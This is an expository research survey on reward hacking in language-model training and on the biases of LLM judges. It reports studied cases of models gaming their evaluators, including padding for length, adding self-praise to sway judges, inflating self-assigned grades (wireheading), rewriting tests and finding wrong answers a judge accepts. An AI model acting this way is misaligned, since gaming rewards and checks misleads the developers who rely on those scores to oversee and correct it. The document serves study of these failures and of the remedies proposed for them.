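*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), offers a general explanation called the proxy compression hypothesis. People care about many features of a response, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. A reward model or automatic check compresses these into one number, so responses of very different quality may get the same score. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever of these responses are easiest to produce. When policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they may also preserve shared blind spots.

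The survey sorts the results into four levels. A policy may exploit surface features such as length, produce an answer without the reasoning that should support it, manipulate the evaluator, or interfere with the environment, for example by rewriting tests. This usefully organises many examples and shows that a signal can be vulnerable whether it comes from people, a judge or a program.

The hypothesis is an incomplete explanation. When a good and a bad response score equally, training doesn't favor the bad one unless it is easier to produce. In the cleaning example, the proxy that ignored the kitchen lost information but remained unhackable as long as the robot followed fixed plans. In many of the failures above, though, the worse response scores higher. Compression may cause these reversals as well as ties, but the hypothesis does not specify when.

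It also makes few testable predictions. Wang and colleagues give no way to measure how much a particular reward compresses human goals, so the hypothesis can't predict which of two reward models will fail first. They intend it to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes showed no such effect, although both policies were far less capable than current models. Gao and colleagues' formulas explain less about the causes, but they predicted measurements that nobody had yet made.

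### Limiting the optimisation

The simplest repairs are to stop training before the gold score declines, or to use a KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference model. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty on policies with 1.2 billion parameters. It made the gold score settle earlier, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no better than without a penalty, so the effect was much like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

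*ODIN* reports a similar trade-off for length. A heavier KL penalty kept responses from growing too long, but it also kept the policy closer to its starting model and reduced its win rate.

Training without a reference model can be worse. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the usual KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which does not tie the policy to a reference model. Training with the KL penalty remained stable for policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. With the bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy over-optimised severely at KL divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the smaller and larger policies. A KL budget that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

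Early stopping also requires a way to identify the peak. Gao and colleagues could identify it because they had the gold model. In practice, developers need new human judgements or an independent benchmark, because the score the policy is maximising keeps rising past the peak.

Collecting fresh preferences during training addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model can learn about the responses the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final gold score rises by β d log k. In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, four stages would raise the score at d = 2.7 from about 1.4 to 3.2. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage. Each stage also requires new labels.

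### Combining and editing reward models

Another approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and trust a response only if all of them score it highly. As with a panel of annotators, this helps only where the models make different mistakes, and models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

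*ODIN* targets one known error, the preference for length. Its reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and their sum must predict the annotators' choices. An additional training loss,

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length),

pushes the effect of length into the second output. Developers then discard that output and train the policy on the quality score alone.

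The method almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. Researchers also used it to train policies with PPO and with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. At a given response length, these policies usually beat the starting model more often than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the latter had been tuned more extensively. Subtracting a length penalty from an ordinary reward also helped, but less.

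Most of these comparisons used language models as judges, which may prefer longer answers, so the researchers compared policies at similar lengths. Correcting the reward this way works only for a feature that developers have already identified and can measure. A length correction also cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may reduce the reward for a long answer when the question needs one. Even after the correction, a policy may exploit other errors in the reward model. In the experiments with DPO and related methods, a length correction did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

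Liu and colleagues' method, HARVE, changes a finished reward model without retraining it. The last step of such a model multiplies its hidden state h by a fixed list of weights w to produce the reward, r = w · h. HARVE takes pairs in which the model wrongly preferred a flawed answer and computes the average difference between the hidden states of the flawed and the good answers. It does this for several types of flaw, which gives several directions in the space of hidden states. It then reduces the part of w that lies along those directions:

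w_new = w − a P w,

where P picks out that part of w and a sets the strength of the edit. With a = 1, moving the hidden state along one of these directions no longer changes the reward. For all eight models, the selected strength was above 1, between 1.1 and 2.5, so the edited models penalised what they had previously rewarded.

Liu and colleagues report that the edit increased accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points, though the results they list for the eight models average about 24. On flaws the edit did not target, accuracy rose for five models and fell slightly for three. The models ranged from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, which suggests that the method is not specific to one model.

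However, the gains were measured on fixed pairs of responses, not on policies trained against the edited models. A policy could exploit errors in directions that the edit didn't change. It might also exploit the reversed preference, for instance by adding needless caveats to its responses when the edited reward model penalises their absence.

### Penalising new exploits as they appear

Baldo and colleagues showed why correcting a reward model's known errors may not be enough. They used responses from earlier training to make about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the rejected response contained a known exploit, and added them to the original 30,000. The retrained reward model's accuracy on a test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against it, quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, and most of the exploits were new.

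Their own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time, written as a description of the pattern. A smaller language model then checks every new response against the current list, and the reward becomes

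r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply).

A penalty leaves the list once no response triggers it. Common patterns usually became much rarer without disappearing, so their penalties stayed.

Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps of 512 responses each and measured quality in each task with a separate benchmark, on which higher scores are better.

| | Counselling, best point | Counselling, end | Stories, best point | Stories, end |
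|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties improved both the best and final results, while the reward model's scores ended lower than without them. Quality still fell after its peak, but by less than half as much as without them, and it might keep falling in longer training. The method also improved results in multi-turn conversations with a simulated patient, where training on the reward model alone again led to a decline.

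Of the repairs that alter the reward, this one has the most direct evidence, because Baldo and colleagues trained a large policy against it and measured the outcome with something other than the reward. The measurement was not fully independent, because GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also graded the main counselling results. A second grader, Kimi K3, confirmed that the policy trained on the reward model alone got worse. Its score fell from a peak of 3.85 to 3.54 at the end.

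Dynalize can only react to an exploit after it has appeared in several responses, and checking every response adds computation to training. The reward also depends on a language model's judgement of whether each penalty applies. If those judgements are wrong in a predictable way, the policy may learn to exploit them as well.

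## Why a model's verdict changes with the prompt

Baldo and colleagues use a language model to decide whether each penalty applies to a response. Other methods, including self-judgement, let a language-model judge supply the whole reward, which is far cheaper than human annotation. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But a judge's verdict depends on its prompt, and can change when someone swaps the order of two responses or rewords an instruction, even though the question stays the same.

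### Three ways to ask

A judge can score one response at a time. *Self-Judge* (Ye and Ng, 2024) prompts the judge to explain its assessment and then write a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, so that a program can find the number. Many prompts use a scale from 1 to 5 and include a rubric that describes what each score means. Whole numbers are coarse, and two responses that both get a 4 can't be ranked against each other. Developers can get a finer score by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If it gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the score is 4.4.

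The judge can also see two responses and choose the better one. A program then reads the label the judge writes, such as "A" or "B", or compares the probabilities of the two labels. Comparing responses directly can reveal differences that separate scores miss, but comparing every pair among eight rollouts takes 28 calls to the judge, while scoring each rollout once takes eight.

The third way is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response is correct, and read the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. This is fast because the judge generates no text, but a score of 0.75 does not necessarily mean that 75% of such responses are correct. The score also depends on how readily the model answers "Yes" to a question in that form.

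### Random errors and consistent ones

Some errors do more harm in training than others. Suppose a judge would always prefer a good response to a bad one, but 20% of its verdicts flip at random. The good response wins 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, so the gap in expected reward shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The training signal is weaker but still favors the good response, and collecting more verdicts averages out the noise.

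Suppose the judge adds 0.5 to the score of every response that contains a bulleted list. Collecting more verdicts will not remove this bias, just as it would not remove an error that annotators share. In the closed-form optimum with β = 0.1, the bias multiplies by e^5, or about 150, the odds of a response with a list relative to an equally good one without a list.

A consistent bias is dangerous when it favours some property of the responses, because the policy can learn to produce more of that property. Other consistent errors are less dangerous. If a change of wording lowers all scores by one point, GRPO cancels the change when it subtracts the group mean. If the judge prefers whichever response comes first, developers can turn that preference into noise by randomising the order.

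### The order of the responses

Zheng and colleagues sampled two answers from GPT-3.5 to each of 80 questions and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. When the verdict changed, the judges had mostly picked whichever answer came first. The test was hard because some of the answers were nearly indistinguishable.

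Order also mattered when the answers came from different models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 compare Vicuna-13B's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions. Vicuna won 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second, although the prompt told GPT-4 to ignore the order. Swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 46.3% of the questions, but on only 5.0% when Vicuna's opponent was the weaker Alpaca-13B.

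Newer judges differ widely in how often the order of the responses changes their verdicts. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three of them on pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of them and the first in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and hardly favoured either position. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Swapping the order changed 32% to 50% of their verdicts on JudgeBench, a benchmark of pairs in which only one response is correct, and 17% to 38% on a set of more ordinary questions. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model flipped more often on JudgeBench than the 4-billion one.

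These tests show that a newer judge can still have a strong position bias, but they use different pairs, so they don't show a trend over time. Position bias matters less when one response is clearly better. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model, and the same model won overall in all ten runs and in both orders. But GRPO compares rollouts from a single policy, which are probably close in quality more often than answers from two different models.

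Repeating the same prompt measures variation between identical runs, but it can miss larger changes caused by the order of the options. Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons in the original order, with each judge always choosing its most probable token, and no verdict changed. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of the verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* did find some variation between identical runs, using judges on a commercial platform.

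### Wording, criteria and scales

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measures the effect of wording with 12 prompts that all contain the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each prompt to judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. It marked 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful with one prompt and 37.5% with another. Even among prompts with the same structure and framing, the figure varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

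Certain wordings produced higher harmful rates for most models, so much of this variation was a general change in strictness. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, although some in the middle changed places. But the effect varied by topic, with wording shifting the harmful rate by 39.6 points for requests involving copyright and not at all for harassment. An uneven shift does not fully cancel in training, because it can change which responses to the same request pass. Zhang had no human labels to determine which wording was right.

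The same change in wording can also shift different judges' verdicts in the same direction. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) changed the text of the safety policies that judges apply. Moving the exceptions elsewhere in the policy changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. Describing safe content before unsafe content made GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini all more likely to answer "safe", so a panel of these three judges would share the error.

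A judge may also keep its verdict when a change in the criteria should reverse it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations while leaving the responses unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in the tests with Gemma and 32.2% in those with LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and errors in them may explain some of the missing flips, although the researchers checked them by hand. A stable verdict can therefore mean that the judge is ignoring the criteria.

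Scores also depend on the order of items in the prompt. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges favour scores at particular places in the rubric, as if they were answering a multiple-choice question. When one prompt covers several criteria, their order also affects the scores.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers instead, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted the new scores back to the usual scale and counted how often they matched the originals. Because judges also disagree with themselves, the researchers ran the original prompt twice and used that agreement as a baseline:

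effect of reversal = agreement between identical runs − agreement after reversal.

On summaries, gpt-4o-mini repeated its own score 90.1% of the time but matched it only 65.2% of the time after the reversal, an effect of 24.9 percentage points. For the much stronger gpt-5.4, the effect was 4.2 points. On a ten-point scale, the effect rose to 27.2 percentage points for gpt-4o-mini and 15.5 for gpt-5.4. It was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. Larger models did not always do better, as Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters did worse than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

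The exception was gpt-5.4 on JudgeBench, where reversing the scale had no measurable effect. But the model gave the same score in two identical runs only 73.3% of the time, so its scores were noisy even without that bias.

### Length and the model's own writing

Unlike the biases discussed so far, which come from the prompt, length bias is a preference for a property of the response, so training can amplify it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 only 8.7%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges, but not in Skywork. Some judges therefore largely avoid this bias, but developers need to test the one they plan to use.

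A model's preference for its own text is harder to measure. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher rate, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that their data could not determine whether models have this bias. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models can recognise their own summaries and tend to prefer them. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a strong model may choose its own responses because they are better.

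*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to remove this ambiguity by comparing the judge's scores for its own responses with the scores more reliable judges give them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identify a remaining flaw in such comparisons. If a model answered a question wrongly, it may also be bad at judging other answers to that question, so its vote for its own wrong answer could be an ordinary mistake.

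They therefore added a control. They first measured how often the judge chose its own answer when it was worse than a rival answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose that one. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% of its vote on average. This was 19.3 points more than in the control, which implies that other models' wrong answers received about 43%.

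Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery's experiments on news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than inferior summaries from other models. The remaining self-preference was real in some cases, though, and often larger in bigger models. Almost all the judges in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in current models.

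Part of a judge's preference for its own output may depend on who it is told wrote the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections on a task with no correct answer, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered the score, whether or not the label was true.

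Researchers can therefore separate self-preference from real quality when they know the correct answer and have comparable mistakes by other models. For open-ended writing, other language models usually set the standard of quality, and they may share the judge's preferences. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which judges passed up to 50% of wrong answers from their own model family. That figure alone does not show how many wrong answers they would have passed from another family.

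*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that self-preference is partly a preference for text the judge finds highly probable. When a model judges its own rollouts, it may therefore favour the more probable ones. GRPO would cancel a bonus that was equal for every rollout, but it would not cancel this uneven one, so training could make the policy's most typical phrasing even more common.

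### Two verdicts from one model

A model can rank the same two responses differently even when the prompt stays the same. After DPO, it contains two reward models, one given by its verdicts as a judge and the other by the log ratio that DPO fits to preferences. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B for three rounds on preferences it had generated itself, then compared the two reward models. On new pairs, they disagreed 49.5% of the time after the first round and 52.5% after the third. On pairs from the previous round, disagreement fell only from 50.0% to 48.3%.

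The model's verdicts and the log ratio would be expected to disagree 50% of the time if either were guessing, however good the other was. On RewardBench, the verdicts were right only about half the time, while the log ratio did better. The result therefore shows that this small model was a poor judge, but not that stronger models contradict themselves as often.

Zhou and colleagues propose training the two to agree. Let P be the preference between two responses according to the log ratio, and Q the preference according to the judge. The additional loss is

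1[P > τ] · (KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q)) + 1[Q > τ] · (KL(P ‖ Q) + H(P)).

When P gives one of the responses a probability above τ, set to 0.7, the first part of the loss pulls Q towards P while holding P fixed. The second part swaps the roles of P and Q. H is the entropy, which is highest when a preference is 50:50, so the loss also discourages P and Q from matching at 50:50. The method then applies DPO only to pairs for which P and Q give the same response the higher probability.

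Agreement rose well above that of the standard method. On RewardBench, verdicts were also more accurate when the two agreed than when either was used alone. After three rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 24.9%, compared with 10.7% for standard self-judgement. Dropping the agreement loss from the last round still gave 22.7%, but the model had already trained with it for two rounds, so this doesn't show how much the loss contributed overall. The loss doesn't measure whether preferences are correct, so two confident wrong preferences satisfy it as well as two right ones.

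### What agreement reveals

Verdicts can be more reliable when two wordings of a prompt agree. Suppose a developer asks a judge about 100 pairs using two wordings. Each wording gives the right verdict on 75 pairs, and the two agree on 70. On the other 30, exactly one wording is right, so each must be right on 15. That leaves 60 pairs on which both are right and 10 on which both are wrong. The wordings are therefore right on about 86% of the pairs where they agree (60 of 70), while each is right on only 50% of the pairs where they disagree.

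Verdicts are therefore more reliable when the two wordings agree. But combining the two verdicts and tossing a coin when they differ gives 60 + 15 = 75 right answers, no better than using one wording. Accuracy improves if the 30 pairs with differing verdicts are discarded, or if graded scores are used and the model tends to be more confident under the wording that gives the right answer.

If the errors were independent, both wordings would be wrong on only about 6 pairs, and agreed verdicts would be right 90% of the time. The additional shared errors suggest a common cause. Suppose that in all 10 pairs where both wordings are wrong, the judge prefers a longer but worse response, whatever the wording. Adding more wordings would not remove those 10 errors. Discarding disagreements would raise the bias's share of the errors from 10 of 25 for each wording to all 10 that remain.

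Shaik and colleagues tested judge models by swapping the order of the two answers rather than changing the wording of the prompt. On JudgeBench, the verdicts in the original order were right 60% to 69% of the time when swapping did not change them, and 47% to 51% of the time when it did. A changed verdict was a useful warning sign, but at least 31% of the unchanged verdicts were also wrong.

### How much the remedies help

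The standard remedy for position bias is to show the judge the two responses in both orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same response both times, and otherwise call it a tie. Wang and colleagues average the scores from both orders. They also ask the judge to give its reasons before the scores, because reasons written after a score cannot influence it. They compared the results with the majority verdict of three annotators on 80 questions.

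| | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Score first, one order | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Reasons first, one order | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Reasons first, six samples in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Reasons first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |

With six samples in total, using both orders added only 1.6 points for GPT-4, or about one question. Individual annotators matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, but their own judgements counted towards that majority.

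Asking for reasons helped more in mathematics. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten problems in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials by default, in 6 when it reasoned first, and in 3 when it was given a reference solution. But with Roytburg and colleagues' control in place, reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, especially with Qwen models.

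Varying the prompt can also make scores more accurate. Xu and colleagues found that a few random orderings of the rubric were enough to reduce the error for most models. Kim and colleagues averaged scores from the normal and reversed scales, which increased accuracy in 17 of 21 settings and lowered it in two. Only nine of the gains were clearly distinguishable from chance, and part of the improvement may come from averaging, which produces fewer ties.

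Calibration estimates a judge's bias and subtracts it. Suppose a judge chooses the first response with probability 0.73 when A comes first and 0.62 when B comes first. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are 1.0 and 0.5. Their average, 0.75, is the judge's preference for the first position. Half their difference, 0.25, is its preference for A, which means it would choose A with probability 56% without the position bias. If the position bias were the same for every pair, developers could estimate it once and then show each pair in only one order, but it may vary between pairs. Shaik and colleagues used the judge's hidden states to partly predict which verdicts would flip, though they did not test whether this would save computation.

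Judges still make many errors with these remedies. After averaging both scales, the four open judges in Kim and colleagues' study picked the correct answer on only 84% to 90% of JudgeBench pairs. *JudgeBench* (2024) reported a much lower 56.6% for a judge based on GPT-4o, although that judge compared the responses side by side. Stronger models make better judges partly because they can solve more of the problems themselves. Changing the order, wording or scale would not correct a preference for length or familiar phrasing that a judge shows under every prompt.

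## Training a model on its own verdicts

A judge's biases matter more when a model learns from its own verdicts. In the basic form of this training, the model writes several responses to a prompt and judges them, and an algorithm such as DPO or GRPO makes the preferred ones more likely. The updated model then repeats the cycle. No person labels the responses, so developers can run the loop for as long as they can pay for the computation.

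Repeated rounds of training can turn a small bias into a large one. If each round uses the newest model as its reference model, the KL penalty limits the change in each round but not over the whole run. In the closed-form optimum, one round multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. After k rounds the factor is exp(kΔr/β), the same as for a single round with β/k.

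Suppose a judge compares two equally good responses, one of which contains self-praise, and prefers that one 60% of the time. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of self-praise by 1.5. If 10% of responses contain it at the start, about 46% do after five rounds. This assumes the judge's preference stays the same. Developers can ensure this by freezing the judge, but then it cannot improve along with the policy.

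### Principles instead of labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an early form of this training, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a short list of principles about avoiding harm. The model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own responses. It also compares pairs of responses and chooses the one that fits a principle better. A reward model learns from these choices as it would from human ones, then provides the reward for reinforcement learning. Researchers call training with model-made preference labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

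Human preferences still had a large influence. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *SALMON* that RLAIF had mostly been used to make models safer after RLHF. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, GPT-4 gave Claude-v1, which combined RLHF with Constitutional AI, 7.90 out of 10 and ChatGPT 7.94. The comparison is weak evidence of what Constitutional AI contributed, because the two models differed in many other ways.

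In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had one model both generate responses and judge them. They used its judgements to create preference pairs, trained the model on those pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with the updated model for several rounds. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) credit the method with significant gains on benchmarks.

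Those gains may not extend to longer conversations. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used the method as a baseline and found that its score on the second turn of MT-Bench dropped sharply after training that focused on first turns. A variant in which the model also judged its own judgements lost only a little on the second turn, and its second-turn score improved in later rounds. In the first round of both methods, the researchers discarded pairs whose preferred response was longer than 2,500 characters, presumably to stop the judge from rewarding length.

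### A new principle against self-praise

Sun and colleagues wanted to use RLAIF on a model that had never gone through RLHF. Their reward model takes a list of principles as input along with each response, so developers can change what it rewards by editing the list.

The training data came from pairs of responses to about 9,800 prompts. The policy judged which response in each pair followed a given principle better, and the preference score was log P(A) − log P(B), averaged over both orders of the responses. Each training example included a random selection of principles, some reversed, and the label came from the principle with the largest difference in scores. The reversed principles taught the reward model to handle prohibitions.

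In early training runs, the policy raised its reward by giving general advice instead of a concrete solution, adding unnecessary lessons after answering, and praising its own responses. Developers using ordinary RLHF would have collected new comparisons to correct these problems. Sun and colleagues instead wrote a new principle for each one, such as an instruction not to comment on one's own response.

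They tested the remedy on pairs from HH-RLHF. To mislead the judge, they added a sentence to one response, apparently the one annotators had rejected, calling it helpful, accurate and safe. The figures below are the percentages of pairs on which each judge agreed with the annotators.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with added praise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model before training on principles | 71.8% | 56.3% |
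| Policy, asked which response is more helpful | 68.4% | 20.0% |
| Reward model with helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Reward model with the principle against self-comment | 69.8% | 89.8% |

The praise misled the policy on four pairs out of five, and it misled the reward model trained on the policy's labels slightly more often. Before that training, the reward model had learned only from existing preference datasets, and the praise misled it much less often. The weakness therefore probably came from the policy's verdicts.

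The new principle corrected the problem without any new labels. But accuracy was then higher with the praise than without it, which suggests that the reward model was using the praise to identify the worse response rather than judging the answers better. People also had to find the problem by reading responses, a task that Baldo and colleagues later gave to a language model.

Reinforcement learning raised the policy's MT-Bench score from 6.91 to 7.37, compared with 6.88 for LLaMA-2-Chat-70b, a model trained with over a million human preferences. LLaMA-2-Chat-70b did better on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 92.7% to the policy's 88.3%. GPT-4 judged the responses on both benchmarks, and Sun and colleagues left human evaluation to future work. They list their model as using no preference annotations, although the first stage of the reward model's training included 160,000 human preferences from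 HH-RLHF.

### Higher scores, worse essays

A model's own verdicts can mislead it even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model act as both judge and author to improve college application essays. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 using a rubric and suggested changes, and the author then rewrote it. The researchers repeated this cycle five times for each of 23 essays, without changing the model's weights.

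The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. They then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays with the same rubric. Three people graded each essay, and nobody saw two essays from the same sequence.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing any earlier rounds, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. The model could therefore grade an essay reasonably well in isolation, but it inflated its scores during the exchange.

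The judge's scores were clearly inflated relative to human scores when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and more so when both saw three. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, though with only 23 essays per combination, the study could have missed a smaller one. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The judge was probably not just rewarding essays for following its earlier advice, since it had seen earlier advice in every combination.

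GPT-4 also scored the essays too highly, but its revisions improved them, since the human scores rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues call the failure in-context reward hacking because it happens within a conversation rather than through training.

### When the grade is the reward

In the essay experiment, the model could not earn reward by inflating its scores. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested what happens when a model's grade for its own work becomes its training reward. Wireheading means manipulating how a reward is measured instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage.

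They first give a condition under which wireheading is the best strategy. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an action a_w is always available and always earns 1. Suppose also that honest work on the task earns at most r_task on average, where r_task is less than 1. Then for every honest action a in every situation s,

Q*(s, a_w) − Q*(s, a) ≥ 1 − r_task > 0.

Q* is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action and then acts optimally, with a reward t steps later multiplied by γ^t, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Always choosing a_w earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. An honest action earns at most r_task immediately and γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.8, wireheading earns 10, while one honest action followed by optimal play earns at most 9.8.

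A model that sets its own reward can always give itself full marks, so it meets the condition whenever its honest work would earn less. The proof identifies the best strategy but does not show that training will find it. It also does not apply directly to a separate judge, because no answer is guaranteed to get full marks from a separate judge.

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, solve single-digit arithmetic problems and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one version, the model graded its own output and that grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from the correct answer or, for summaries, from ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference summary. A control version had no self-grading.

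When Llama was trained on its own grades, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, but its ROUGE score was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control. Its grades exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews.

On summaries, the model's grades were about 0.55 too high even when they did not affect training, so the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. The 0.55 may itself overstate the model's overconfidence, because a good summary can use different words from the reference and get a low ROUGE score. The drop from 0.20 to 0.05 is better evidence that self-grading harmed the summaries.

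Mistral still solved 75% of the arithmetic problems while inflating its grades, so wireheading did not always stop a model from doing the task. The experiment covered only two fairly small models. It also made cheating unusually easy, because the training directly reinforced high grades. Most self-judgement methods reinforce only the response, so to cheat, the policy has to find a response that the judge will overrate.

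### Wrong answers that a judge accepts

In 2025, researchers described trained policies that won a judge's approval with openings that contained no answer, such as a line announcing a solution. A repeated opening does not prove that a policy is exploiting the judge, though. In one training run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), 94% of the responses started with the same line, yet a separate evaluator rated their quality highly.

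Simonds and colleagues tracked the problem in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses basic arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. The policy, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote the solutions, and a frozen copy of the same model judged them. The judge received only the text that the policy had marked as its answer, so the policy could not influence the verdict with a persuasive explanation. A program also checked every answer, but its results did not affect the reward.

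The researchers tried four judge prompts, some much more explicit than others. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with every prompt. With three of the prompts, the policy later found wrong answers that the judge accepted, so the reward rose without a matching rise in accuracy. The most explicit prompt kept working, and the policy trained with it improved by about 20% over the starting model, roughly as much as a policy trained on the program's checks.

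Without the program, the rising reward would have looked like progress with all four prompts.

### Self-checking that kept improving

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports a more encouraging result, also on Countdown. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. Each model judged its own answers as true or false, and these verdicts were used as the reward. For comparison, the researchers trained models with rewards based on a program's checks and with rewards for confident answers.

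Both models became more accurate when trained on their own verdicts than when trained on the confidence reward. Reward accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched the program's, fell around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of correct answers rose throughout. The researchers interpret the dip as an attempt by the policy to exploit the judge, and the recovery as a sign that it was learning to solve the puzzles.

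The recovery in reward accuracy is weak evidence on its own that the judge was not exploited. If 60% of a policy's answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has a reward accuracy of 60%, and this figure rises as the policy improves. The steady rise in correct answers is more convincing, because the program measured it independently of the judge. A judge that accepted everything would also leave GRPO with no training signal, since every answer would receive the same reward.

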